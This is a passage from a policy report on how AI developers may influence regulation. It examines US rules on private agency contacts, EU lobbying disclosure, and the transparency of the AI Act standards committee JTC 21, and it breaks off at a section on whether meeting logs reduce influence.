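Companies that agree with their competitors to slow down may break competition law, so even a sincere developer might need an exception. An exception with an expiry date that let companies share test results about dangerous capabilities while a public official is present would help safety and do little to restrain trade. But if the exception also covered private agreements on release dates, companies could do what Gomez accuses them of.

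The design of a slowdown matters for the same reason. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of its closest rival. If everyone stops training new models for a year, the leader is still six months ahead at the end and has had another year of sales with no new competition. If the limit applies only to models more capable than the best one already on the market, the rival can use the year to catch up. A leader that supports the second kind of limit risks losing its lead. One that supports only the first may still be sincere, since a complete stop could be safer, but it risks much less.

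A drafter can choose among these provisions without first determining developers' motives. Published criteria for auditors and neutral funding for the people who write the standards would burden a sincere developer very little, and would remove much of what a developer seeking barriers to competition hoped to gain. Motive matters more in deciding whether to call the result capture, because Carpenter and Moss's test requires intent.

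## What must US agencies disclose about private contacts?

A US agency writing a rule through notice and comment may meet privately with a developer, and the law doesn't require it to disclose meetings held before it proposes the rule. After the proposal, disclosure depends mostly on the agency's own policy and on whether the rule relies on what the developer said. Talks on a voluntary agreement such as the White House Accord usually don't have to be disclosed.

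The Administrative Procedure Act bars private contacts in trial-like proceedings, in which an agency decides a dispute or makes a rule after a formal hearing. An official who has a private conversation about the merits of such a case must put a summary on the public record, and the party that started the conversation may have to show why it shouldn't lose the case as a result. But section 553, which governs notice-and-comment rulemaking, doesn't mention private contacts. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules, spent more than twenty years working out how to treat them in that kind of rulemaking.

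### Lunches, turkeys and a television channel

In March 1957 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) moved a television channel from Springfield, Illinois, to St. Louis. Harry Tenenbaum, who ran a St. Louis station that wanted the channel, had visited the commissioners one by one in their offices. *Sangamon Valley Television Corp. v. United States* (D.C. Circuit, 1959) records that he also took every commissioner to lunch and gave each of them turkeys two years in a row. Ten days before the decision, and seven weeks after the deadline for reply comments, he wrote to each commissioner that the channel would reach 166,700 more Illinois homes from St. Louis than from Springfield. His opponents mainly argued that the move would deprive Illinois of television service, but they couldn't dispute his figure because they didn't know about it.

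The FCC argued that none of this mattered because assigning channels to cities was rulemaking. The court threw out the decision for two reasons. First, whatever the proceeding was called, it settled "conflicting private claims to a valuable privilege", and basic fairness required the FCC to do that in the open. Second, the FCC broke its own rule by letting Tenenbaum ignore the deadline for comments.

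Both reasons are still good law. Most AI safety rules fall outside the first, since a rule such as a deadline for reporting incidents applies to every developer and doesn't award anything to one of them. But if an agency used a rule to choose one of three firms to audit all advanced models, the firms would be competing for something much like a television channel, and a court could void the rule because of a private lunch with the drafters. The second reason applies more widely, because an agency that voluntarily adopts a disclosure rule must then follow it.

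### The high point of disclosure

The same court went much further in *Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). The FCC had limited the films and sports that pay cable channels could show, to protect ordinary television. When the court ordered the FCC to list its private contacts during the rulemaking, the FCC filed a document of more than 60 pages. In the five months before it adopted the main rules, broadcasters had met FCC personnel about 18 times, cable companies nine times, and film and sports interests five times each. Public-interest groups had not met them at all. In one conversation, broadcasters had described the kind of regulation they "could live with".

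The list didn't show what most people had said, and the judges admitted that they couldn't draw firm conclusions about how the contacts had affected the rules. They still objected to the contacts, for three reasons that don't require proof of influence, let alone capture. A court can't tell whether a decision was reasonable if it sees only part of what the agency saw. Nobody can correct a biased or mistaken claim made in secret. And secrecy is unfair to the people excluded from the private contacts.

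The court then set a rule for all notice-and-comment proceedings. Agencies generally didn't have to put contacts from before a proposal in the public file, but they had to disclose any information that formed the basis for their action. After the proposal, officials involved in the decision should refuse to discuss it privately with interested parties. If they did discuss it, they had to put a summary in the docket immediately so that others could reply.

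Judge George MacKinnon accepted this rule for the pay cable case, where rival industries had a lot of money at stake, but thought it far too broad for rulemaking in general. His view soon prevailed. *Home Box Office* survives mainly in its standard that private contacts are acceptable as long as they don't "frustrate judicial review or raise serious questions of fairness". The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, still quotes that standard in *Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking* (2025).

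### The courts retreat

The retreat began within months, in *Action for Children's Television v. FCC* (1977). A campaign group had asked the FCC in 1970 for rules on children's programmes and the advertising shown with them. The FCC's chairman met the National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's trade association, which proposed to tighten its own standards. The FCC accepted this self-regulation for the time being and adopted no rules on the practices it covered. The campaigners had no chance to comment on the association's specific proposals.

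Judge Tamm, writing for a panel that included MacKinnon, upheld the FCC's decision. The FCC had explained its reasons, an earlier chairman had also met the campaigners, and nobody was competing for a specific privilege. Tamm asked why, if agencies had to disclose every private contact, officials shouldn't also take lie-detector tests to check that their summaries were complete. The panel held only that *Home Box Office* didn't apply to contacts that had taken place before that ruling, but the opinion also argued for limiting the disclosure rule to cases like *Sangamon Valley*.

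Of these cases, this one is most like the White House Accord, because an industry privately offered voluntary standards and the government accepted them in place of rules. Tamm thought the FCC might have been "impolitic" not to invite comments on the offer, especially as it had no need to hurry, but he did not find the failure to do so unlawful.

A year later the Supreme Court limited the procedures that judges could demand of any agency. According to Open Casebook, the dispute began with a 1974 rule on how to treat the environmental hazards of the uranium fuel cycle when licensing nuclear reactors. The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down because it found the hearing procedures inadequate. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978). Agencies may add to the procedures in the statute, but courts generally may not require them to do so, and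 any exceptions are "extremely rare".

*Vermont Yankee* didn't concern private meetings, so it didn't overrule *Home Box Office*. But it removed much of the support for the broad version of the *Home Box Office* rule, since section 553 doesn't require officials to refuse meetings or summarise them. Courts kept the power to reject an agency's rule if the public record doesn't justify it.

### Coal and the Clean Air Act

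The leading case today is the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), about limits on sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired power plants. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) claimed that the EPA was leaning toward a limit of 0.55 pounds per million units of heat until a draft leaked and the coal industry responded with a private lobbying "blitz". The final limit was 1.2 pounds. After the comment period closed, the EPA accepted almost 300 written submissions and took part in nine meetings that EDF challenged. National Coal Association officials attended one of these meetings, in the office of Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state.

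The EPA had put all the late documents in the docket, along with notes on seven of the nine meetings. EDF learned of the other two meetings from an EPA official's calendar, which it obtained through a freedom of information request after the rule was final.

The court found no violation. When Congress tightened the ban on private contacts in formal proceedings in 1976, it chose not to extend the ban to notice-and-comment rulemaking. The judges also thought that unelected officials who make general policy should be accessible to the public, including the industries they regulate. They saw less danger of a secret record because the Clean Air Act forbids the EPA to base a rule on information outside the docket. The EPA therefore had to docket a conversation only if it contained information of central relevance to the rule, and the agency had considerable freedom to decide which ones did.

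The main weakness in EDF's case was that it had attended the most important meeting, on April 5, 1979. When the coal association presented new data there, EDF questioned its assumptions, and two weeks later it sent the EPA a detailed rebuttal. The EPA didn't issue the rule until June. The judges implied that they would have been stricter if crucial documents had arrived too late for anyone to answer.

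One of the undocketed meetings was a background briefing for Senate staff, and the other was a White House briefing for the President. The court admitted that pressure from a President could lead an agency to adopt a rule that the record supports but that it would not otherwise have chosen, and that courts had no way to police this. The same thing can happen after a meeting with a developer. If the docket contains reasonable arguments for both a 3-day and a 15-day reporting deadline, a private conversation can persuade the drafters to choose 15 days without appearing in their published reasons, and this can be lawful.

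Even if the EPA had broken the rules, EDF would have had to show a substantial likelihood that the limit would have been significantly different if the agency had followed them. That nearly requires an outsider to prove influence, which is hardest when the agency hasn't disclosed the conversation.

### What ACUS advises

ACUS responded to *Home Box Office* in 1977 with Recommendation 77-3, *Ex parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking Proceedings*. It opposed a general ban on private contacts, which it thought would make rulemaking slow, complicated and expensive. It advised agencies to keep a public file of written communications received after a rule is proposed, and to experiment with ways of disclosing important conversations. ACUS conceded that disclosure wouldn't give everyone a full chance to reply. That would require something like a trial, where named parties are present for every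 argument, but a general rule may affect thousands of people.

In Recommendation 2014-4, ACUS is more specific. It advises agencies to disclose every substantive conversation that takes place after a proposal, with the date, place, participants and a written summary. If the drafters rely on significant new information received privately, they should publish it and consider reopening the comment period. An agency that can't meet everyone who asks should consider a public meeting. ACUS's 2025 bulletin is narrower for contacts after the comment period closes. It recommends disclosing them if they contained significant new information that the agency considered or relied on.

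Recommendation 2014-4 tells agencies not to restrict contacts before a proposal and leaves disclosure up to each agency. ACUS reasoned that early conversations help an agency learn the subject and are less likely to cause harm. In 1995, President Clinton had similarly told agencies to abolish their restrictions on early contacts, apart from simple requirements to disclose who met whom, when, where and why.

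This reasoning makes sense if the harm is a bad fact that nobody can challenge. If a developer gives drafters a misleading figure early on and it appears in the proposal, critics have the whole comment period to attack it. The reasoning is weaker when the concern is the rule's design. With the debit card rule, for example, the comment period changed the level of the price cap but not the staff's earlier decision to use one. The evidence suggests that early meetings may matter more than later ones, yet disclosure begins only after the proposal.

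This advice is not binding, as ACUS acknowledged in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2014). It also doesn't cover White House review or agency guidance documents, even those on which the agency voluntarily sought comments.

### Agencies with stricter rules

The FCC, which lost both *Sangamon Valley* and *Home Box Office*, now handles most rulemakings under "permit-but-disclose" rules. Anyone may discuss a proposed rule with the commissioners or staff, but must then file a memo, normally within two business days, that lists everyone who attended and summarises the arguments. The FCC (1997) revised these rules, with effect from June of that year. Making the visitor write the memo saves staff time but lets the visitor decide how to describe the conversation. The FCC also bans most lobbying in roughly the last week before the commissioners vote, a rule that would have prevented the final rush of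 visits in the pay cable case.

The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads, inherited a ban on private contacts during rulemakings. Its predecessor had adopted the ban in 1977, when several courts regarded such contacts as suspect. The Board made exceptions for two rulemakings in 2015 and 2016, and many of the companies and trade groups that took part said they valued the chance to talk to Board members or staff. The Board's *Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking Proceedings* (2018) replaced the ban with a duty to disclose contacts made after the Board proposes a rule.

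Several commenters, including the railroads' trade association, objected that contacts before a proposal would stay secret. The association wanted disclosure to start when the Board issued an advance notice, and warned that people who can talk to officials secretly have less reason to put their views on the record. A grain industry group suggested that each proposal simply list everyone who had given the Board input. The Board had published such a list at least once before. Regulated companies sometimes prefer disclosure, perhaps because each worries about what its customers and competitors are telling the regulator.

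Other agencies publish meeting logs though they have no general duty to do so. SEC staff keep one for the agency's cryptocurrency task force, and the *Crypto Task Force Meetings* page links to agendas and to materials that visitors supplied. The log covers meetings requested through a public form, so it may miss others. An agency working on AI could set up a similar log in a few days.

### Meetings at the White House

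OIRA has a firmer duty, although it comes from a presidential order, not a statute. Executive Order 12866, issued by President Clinton in 1993, requires OIRA to disclose its substantive communications with anyone outside the executive branch about a rule under review. For meetings, OIRA's *Regulatory Review Disclosure* lists the subject, date and participants. Researchers have used these logs to study lobbying at this stage.

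The order is still in force. OIRA's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* lists a proposed rule on fees for foreign students' work training, received on August 20, 2026, with links to view meetings and request one. In February 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14215 extended this review to independent agencies that had been exempt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, must now submit its rules and guidance to OIRA, which decides whether they are significant enough for a full review (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). If an independent agency writes a significant AI rule, its White House meetings should therefore appear in the log.

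Some later improvements have been less durable. OIRA (2023), in its guidance on a 2023 order by President Biden, suggested helping people who had not usually asked for meetings, discouraging repeat requests from the same people about the same rule, and publishing the log in a machine-readable format. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left the older duty to keep a log in place.

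The log also starts only when a complete draft arrives for review. Nobody can sue OIRA for leaving a meeting out, because the order requiring the log creates no rights for private parties.

### One developer meeting at four moments

Suppose a developer's engineers meet for an hour with agency staff working on a rule for reporting AI incidents. The engineers present slides showing that they took an average of 11 days to trace the cause of 20 past incidents, and they ask for a 15-day deadline. The agency's duty to disclose the meeting depends heavily on when and why it takes place.

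| When they meet | What the law requires | What ACUS advises | Examples of stricter practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a proposal | Nothing about the meeting itself | No restrictions, and disclosure is optional | The SEC's log for its crypto task force |
| After comments close | No general duty to log the meeting, but the public record must support the rule | Disclose significant new information that the agency considered or relied on, and consider reopening comments | The FCC and the Surface Transportation Board require disclosure |
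| During a request for information | Nothing about the meeting itself | The same as before a proposal, if a rule is expected | The Transportation Department recommends disclosure after an advance notice, according to the railroads' association |
| During talks on a voluntary accord | Nothing, unless the companies form an advisory committee | No advice | None under the rules described here |

If the meeting takes place before the agency issues a proposal, the agency can keep it private. If it later uses the 11-day average to justify the proposal, it has to disclose the figure in some form, but not necessarily the rest of the hour-long conversation. A safety group can then ask how the developer chose the 20 incidents, but it can't respond to an argument that persuaded the staff to drop a stricter idea, because that idea never appears in the proposal.

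Now assume that the meeting takes place after comments close, and that the agency had proposed 3 days but then adopts 15. If its only published reason is the 11-day average, and the slides never reached the docket, a court could well send the rule back because nobody had a chance to test the figure. But if three other developers had already argued in their public comments that investigations take about two weeks, the agency can cite those comments instead. The rule would probably survive, even if the drafters changed their minds because of the slides. If the engineers had taken the same slides to OIRA while it was reviewing the draft, OIRA would have had to publish the meeting's date and subject and the engineers' names.

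**During a request for information,** written answers normally go into a public docket, which makes the process look open, but the agency can also hold private meetings. Even the FCC's disclosure rules generally exempt this stage unless the FCC decides otherwise. The usual defence of early secrecy, that outsiders can comment on the proposal later, fails if the request leads to guidance, because there may never be a proposal. Many of the AI dockets that Tran and colleagues studied were requests for information, so this may be the most important disclosure gap in AI policy at present.

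**During talks on a voluntary accord**, section 553 doesn't apply and OIRA has nothing to log, as with the White House Accord. Outsiders can still request records under the Freedom of Information Act, as EDF did, but that law doesn't cover the President's closest advisers, and it usually produces documents only after the decision. An accord could contain the same 15-day deadline as a rule and affect the same hospitals and police departments. The government can defend the difference in disclosure by arguing that a company is free to break a voluntary promise, but that defence becomes weaker if officials later copy the accord into a binding rule.

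### When a group gives the advice

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 can require the government to open meetings that rulemaking law lets it keep closed. The Act applies when the President or an agency sets up or uses a group to get advice, unless all the members are federal employees. The government must give the group a charter, announce its meetings in advance, let the public attend and submit statements, and make its minutes and papers available. It can close a meeting to protect trade secrets or classified information. The group's membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view, although judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce this.

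The Act would apply if an agency asked the same six developers to meet every month and jointly recommend the wording of the incident rule. It generally doesn't apply if the agency meets them separately or asks each for its own opinion at a group meeting, so an agency can keep meeting the same group and avoid the Act by changing what it asks them to do.

Two court decisions have narrowed the Act further. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Act didn't cover an American Bar Association committee that the department regularly consulted about judicial candidates, because the government had neither created nor controlled the committee. On that reasoning, officials could probably consult the private standards body that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are planning without its meetings being opened to the public. In *In re Cheney* (2005), a case about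 a White House energy task force, the D.C. Circuit held that the Act doesn't cover a group of officials even if company representatives attend its meetings, as long as those representatives have no vote or veto.

The second decision probably covers the White House AI task force's meetings with the Accord's signatories, provided that only officials make the task force's decisions. The companies could also argue that they are negotiating their own promises, not advising anyone. The task force has also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk. The council is different because it has outside members and exists to give advice. The full council must discuss its report in public unless one of the exceptions applies, but a smaller group of members can first hear from developers and prepare a draft in private.

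## What must be disclosed when the EU writes AI codes and standards?

The European Commission must publish its managers' meetings with lobbyists, which no general rule requires of US agencies. But independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, and a committee belonging to two private organisations is writing the technical standards for the AI Act. Under the EU's rules, the public therefore learns a good deal about lobbying around these texts but much less about the drafting itself.

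### What officials must disclose

The Transparency Register is a public database of organisations that try to influence EU policy. Registered companies declare roughly how much they spend on lobbying, and consultancies also name their clients. Registration is formally voluntary, but the Commission's senior staff may meet only registered organisations.

Since 2014, commissioners, their personal advisers and the heads of the Commission's departments have had to publish the date and subject of each such meeting and the organisation they met. Two decisions of December 2024 extended this duty to all managers, down to heads of unit, from January 2025, and added a duty to publish minutes.

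The extension matters for AI because the AI Office sits inside a larger department, so its managers ranked too low to be covered by the earlier rules. One of them could have met a developer in autumn 2024, while the chairs were writing the first draft of the Code, without publishing any record of the meeting. The rules still leave out officials who manage nobody, although these officials often know a text best.

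Regulation 1049/2001 lets EU citizens and residents request documents that the Commission holds. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can take 15 more. It must refuse if disclosure would harm somebody's commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. An applicant who is refused can ask for a review, and then go to court or the European Ombudsman.

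Stricter rules apply to expert groups, which advise the Commission on new laws and policies. Under a 2016 decision, the Commission lists each group's members in a public register, publishes agendas and minutes, and tries to balance the interests represented. Individuals who sit in a personal capacity must declare their interests. Companies and campaign groups can also be members and openly represent themselves.

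### Which rules reached the Code of Practice?

The Code's chairs were outside experts, so the duty to publish meetings didn't cover them. If a developer met a chair alone, these rules didn't require either to disclose it. The new rules do cover contacts like Google's January 2025 meeting with the Commission, if a manager or someone more senior took part. The developer workshops fit the rules poorly even if AI Office managers attended, because the 2014 version defined a meeting as bilateral and a workshop had about 30 companies.

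The expert-group rules don't seem to have applied to the Code's working groups either. Those rules would have required the Commission to publish a list of members, but Nicole Pfister Fetz had to copy names from her screen. Nearly 1,000 participants would have made an unwieldy expert group, but the workshops were small enough for ordinary minutes and a public list of companies.

People did obtain documents about the workshops through access requests, but only after the Code was finished. Correspondence on AsktheEU shows that the Commission was slow to handle Mateus Carvalho's request for the Code's records. It extended its first deadline, missed the second, and by Carvalho's count took about 39 working days to propose a limit of 15 documents. Carvalho objected that the limit had no specific basis in EU legislation or case law, and that other applicants had received many more documents.

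Even an answer within the legal deadlines could have come too late for anyone who wanted to respond to the developers. The two legal periods add up to six weeks, while participants in the Code's working groups had two weeks to comment in writing. A safety group that requested the workshop minutes on the day a draft came out could have received them a month after comments closed, without the reply being late.

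### A committee with confidential minutes

CEN and CENELEC, two of the three standards bodies that the EU recognises, are writing the AI Act's harmonised standards. In 2021 they set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) for AI. Its standards will cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than the general-purpose models that the Code covers. The standards still affect large developers because they sell high-risk systems or supply the models inside them.

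*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that such standards have long been used to certify that products are safe, but never before to certify compliance with fundamental rights. This makes the committee's choices more political than ordinary product specifications. One of its drafts deals with bias in AI systems, and another sets out how to decide whether a system's risks are acceptable.

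Outsiders can't see who argues for what in the committee. According to the European Commission's 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, working documents shouldn't leave the participating bodies under the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC. Under a code of conduct presented at the start of every meeting, experts also shouldn't reveal who gave them information, or that person's affiliation, unless the person consents or those details are in the official minutes, which go only to members.

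Finding out who employs the members is harder still. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who pays them. A French engineer who works for Microsoft would appear only as an appointee of the French standards body.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) points out that anyone interested can register with a national standards body and ask to take part. This would let a campaigner read the minutes but not publish them, and following years of technical meetings takes money that small groups often lack.

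The public can formally comment near the end, when CEN and CENELEC put each finished draft through a public enquiry, open to all interested parties through the national bodies, before the national members take a final vote. This stage can make a difference. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), published for the committee, reports that a draft on quality management drew 1,288 comments in an enquiry that closed in January 2026. The draft also failed to win enough support from the national members, by either number of countries or population.

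Like the American comment period, the enquiry comes after the drafters have settled most of the design. Commenters can object to a weak requirement in the draft, but they can't look up whether a developer proposed it or which alternatives the committee rejected.

### When does a standard become law?

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder to treat harmonised standards as a private matter. The first arose after James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, sued a supplier over crushed stone that had damaged a building. The case depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret a text that a private body had written.

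In 2016 the Court ruled that it could interpret the standard because the standard was part of EU law. A private organisation had drafted it, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and published its reference in the Official Journal. Publication gave the standard its legal effect, the presumption of compliance.

Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. According to johansen.se's *When the technical meets the political*, the Commission refused and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021, but the Court of Justice overturned that decision on March 5, 2024. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

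The Court didn't decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards. Ducato (2023) reports that Advocate General Medina, who advised the Court on the case, seriously doubted that it could, even if the standards weren't part of EU law.

JTC 21's drafts have no legal effect yet, and the Commission bases its case for secrecy on this. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. Because nobody can rely on a draft to show compliance, the Commission says, the 2024 judgment doesn't require anyone to publish drafts, minutes, agendas or experts' contributions. It also argues that releasing this preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, so Regulation 1049/2001 obliges it to refuse.

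The first half of this argument seems right, because both judgments depend on the legal effects of a finished standard, and a draft that failed its vote has none. But the public may still have a strong interest in seeing drafts. Besides needing finished laws so they can obey them, people need drafts so they can change them. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on whether an overriding public interest could also cover minutes and lists of participants.

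The commercial argument is stronger for drafts than for the other documents. National standards bodies sell standards, and a company with a free copy of a nearly final draft might not buy the finished one. A list of employers probably has no commercial value. In January 2025 the Commission had also cited data protection, which is a better reason to withhold a list of people, but CEN and CENELEC could name the organisations without naming the individuals.

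It is also unclear whether the Commission holds the documents. In May 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked it for the experts' affiliations and for the minutes of one of JTC 21's working groups. In August the Commission answered that its digital department didn't receive the minutes directly and held nothing that showed the affiliations. Yet five officials in the AI Office can log in to the platform where the committee stores its minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory didn't ask for a review of the answer, so nobody has tested in this dispute whether reading a document on somebody else's platform counts as holding it.

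### Who sits on the committee?

Without a public list of JTC 21's members, outsiders and the Commission have had to estimate how many come from industry, and their estimates conflict.

| Estimate | People counted | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory, January 2025 | 143 members it could identify | 55%, including consultancies |
| Commission, January 2025 | More than 200 registered experts, but no official statistics | "the majority" |
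| Commission, February 2026, citing a survey from spring 2025 | 146 people who responded, out of 195 eligible | Less than half |

Kroet reported that Corporate Europe Observatory counted 54 of the 143 members as coming from companies and 24 from consultancies. At least 13 members worked for four American companies (Microsoft, IBM, Google and Amazon). Academics made up 16% of the members and civil society 9%. In the survey the Commission later cited, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half.

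Both results could be accurate, because the survey may have counted as independents some self-employed consultants whom the campaigners counted as industry. Taking all 24 consultancy members out of the industry group would cut industry's share in the campaigners' count from 55% to 38%. A consultant might advise a trade union one month and Google the next, so neither label is reliable unless consultants name their clients, as they must in the Transparency Register.

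People missing from the data could also reverse either result. The campaigners failed to identify at least 57 of the registered experts. If none of those 57 came from a company or a consultancy, industry's share of 200 experts would be 39%. In the survey, 146 eligible people responded and 49 didn't. If 76 of the respondents (52%) came from outside industry and all 49 nonrespondents worked for companies, the outsiders' true share would be 39%. ETUC warns in its newsletter that the responses may not be representative, but the Commission left out this caution when it cited the survey. The survey also included observers, so it may have counted some Commission officials among the public authorities.

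The Commission's January 2025 statement deserves some weight because it went against the Commission's interest. Asked how they protected the committee from capture, officials conceded that industry had the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. The committee's membership may have changed by the time of the survey a few months later, but a public list of members' employers would let anybody check.

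Even a correct headcount would be a poor measure of influence, because some members attend every drafting session while others mostly read the emails. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and the trade unions lead the group on inclusiveness. The European Commission describes the environmental coalition ECOS, by contrast, as mainly monitoring the work. The EU funds all of these organisations to take part in standards work of every kind, not only AI. The consumer group ANEC gets an average of €1.37 million a year, and the trade unions get €366,000. A large developer can easily afford to pay an engineer to follow AI standards full time.

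Companies also employ many of the experts, which is the usual justification for industry's presence. The campaigners were more troubled by signs of closeness, such as a committee meeting held at Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024. The Commission answered that the Irish standards body had chosen the venue and that a university in Bath had hosted the next meeting. Providing a room is a small favour that wouldn't matter much if the public could read the minutes.

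### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name the clients they represent, publish the committee's minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It modelled these changes on the rules for expert groups.

The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK in September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she objected to the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the content of standards or for how the standards bodies produced them. She found this hard to reconcile with the Court's view that the Commission must monitor their work in detail.

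In its reply the Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found several problems, including requirements with the wrong level of detail. The Commission had also rejected an existing international standard on AI management for complying with the AI Act's rules on quality management. That standard addresses risks to the organisation using it, whereas the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights.

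These checks could stop a committee from writing a standard that falls short of the law. They have less effect on choices among lawful options, because the Commission says it can't interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. Suppose the law allowed a hiring system to be tested for bias on either 1,000 or 10,000 past applications, and the committee chose 1,000 because a developer argued that more would be too expensive. The Commission could approve the standard without judging that argument, and nobody outside the committee would know the developer had made it.

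The Commission refused to apply the expert-group rules, arguing that experts would have to declare that they had no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. But that declaration is meant for people who sit in expert groups as independent individuals, and companies can join those groups under their own names. JTC 21 could do the same and list each expert beside an employer or client. The Commission had a stronger argument when it said that it would first have to assess how publishing the committee's documents would affect the standards bodies' business model.

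Anjinho closed the case on November 25, 2026, and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, would review the substance of the standards before approving them, and was working to bring in more civil society groups. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions for doing so. The European Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with that request rather than the finding of no maladministration.

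The Ombudsman cleared the Commission's supervision but did not rule on whether developers dominate JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC were not the subject of the inquiry because they aren't EU institutions, and the Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding.

The Commission can put some pressure on the standards bodies. Its request for the AI standards already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they involve small companies and civil society. The Commission could ask for a breakdown of participants by employer in the same report and publish it. It also funds the standards bodies and could attach conditions to future grants.

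A new regulation on standards, which the Commission proposed in October 2026, might go further. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), it would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to involve small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities effectively, and would add transparency and accountability requirements. It would also put finished standards in free public repositories, as the 2024 judgment implies.

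The same proposal is meant to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, partly by making more use of technical specifications from outside the European system. For AI, those could include documents that developers wrote among themselves. Such use would be subject to conditions and safeguards. Unless these require disclosing who wrote the specifications, a more open JTC 21 could adopt requirements from a group whose members and minutes are just as hard to see. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the regulation, and can change it.

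## Do meeting logs and equal access reduce the advantage?

Meeting logs help outsiders find out who may have influenced a rule, but there is little evidence that they reduce that influence. Workshops with equal access, public funding for other groups, and technical staff inside the regulator address the developers' advantage more directly. Hardly anyone has measured how these three affect the text of rules, so the case for them depends mostly on theory and interviews.

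### What bare logs leave out

The British government publishes its ministers' meetings with outsiders in a table with columns for minister, date, organisation and purpose. The Cabinet Office (2025) table for July to September 2025 gives the purpose of a meeting with the defence company Babcock as "To discuss government priorities." That entry is too vague to let anyone answer an argument made at the meeting.

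According to Transparency International UK's *Lobbying, Disclosure and Access to Government* (2026), the purpose column averaged 11 words in the second half of 2025. Entries in Scotland's lobbying register averaged 118 words, which is enough to explain why a meeting took place, what people discussed and what they agreed. But the register covers only conversations in person or by video. According to the Scottish Parliament, lobbyists don't have to register phone calls, emails or letters.

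Logs also miss meetings they are supposed to cover. Three campaign groups studied the British releases for the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a new public body, and found that some meetings proved by other sources were missing, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Report on government transparency releases suggests "enormous room for improvement"*. Anyone who wanted a full list of ministers' meetings also had to search 24 places every quarter. The Good Lobby's *Who is the new EU Parliament meeting* reports that 88 members of the European Parliament (more than 10%) declared no meetings in a year. Some of them may have met nobody, but readers of the log can't tell them apart from members who ignored the rule.

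Late publication may be the worst fault for anyone who wants to respond. The British releases come out three to six months after the meetings. If an American agency published on that schedule, a meeting on the first day of a 30-day comment period would become public at least two months after comments closed. In July 2026, the Ethics and Integrity Commission recommended that departments submit their records monthly and that the government publish them within two more months, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026). That would still allow a delay of about three months. The FCC's deadline of two business days would be much more useful to a safety group writing a comment.

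### What outsiders can find with a log

Even a log entry with few details can lead to better records, because without it people wouldn't know which meetings to ask about. mySociety's *Opening up government ministers' meetings with lobbyists* (2023) describes a British website, run by Transparency International UK, that links each published meeting to a pre-written freedom of information request for the agenda and the list of attendees.

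Researchers can also combine logs with drafts and comments. Logeart (2024), in *Does Access Mean Success?*, studied 482 sets of regulations that the European Commission adopted between 2015 and 2023 without a vote by the Parliament or the member states. The Commission had published a draft of each and taken comments for four weeks before adopting the final text. Logeart checked the organisations that commented against the Commission's published log of meetings held by commissioners, their advisers and heads of department. A comment counted as successful if its wording appeared in the changed parts of the regulation, or if a language model classified the changes as meeting the comment's requests.

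Organisations that had met the Commission wrote longer comments and were more often based in the EU, so Logeart compared them with similar organisations that had commented but had no logged meeting. Those with meetings had 22% to 29% higher odds of success. If a comment had a 13% chance of success without a meeting, even 29% higher odds would raise that chance to only about 16%.

The study can't show that a particular meeting changed a particular regulation, because it counted any meeting before the regulation's adoption as access, whatever its subject, and organisations that arrange meetings may also know better what to ask for. Still, the comparison would have been impossible without the log. The studies of the Volcker Rule, the Federal Reserve and White House review also depended on logs, so the claim that logs help people detect possible influence has good support.

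There is much less evidence that outsiders use logs to answer a developer's argument in time. In *Sierra Club v. Costle*, the Environmental Defense Fund rebutted the coal industry's data in time, but it had attended the meeting, so it didn't need a log.

### Do logs reduce influence?

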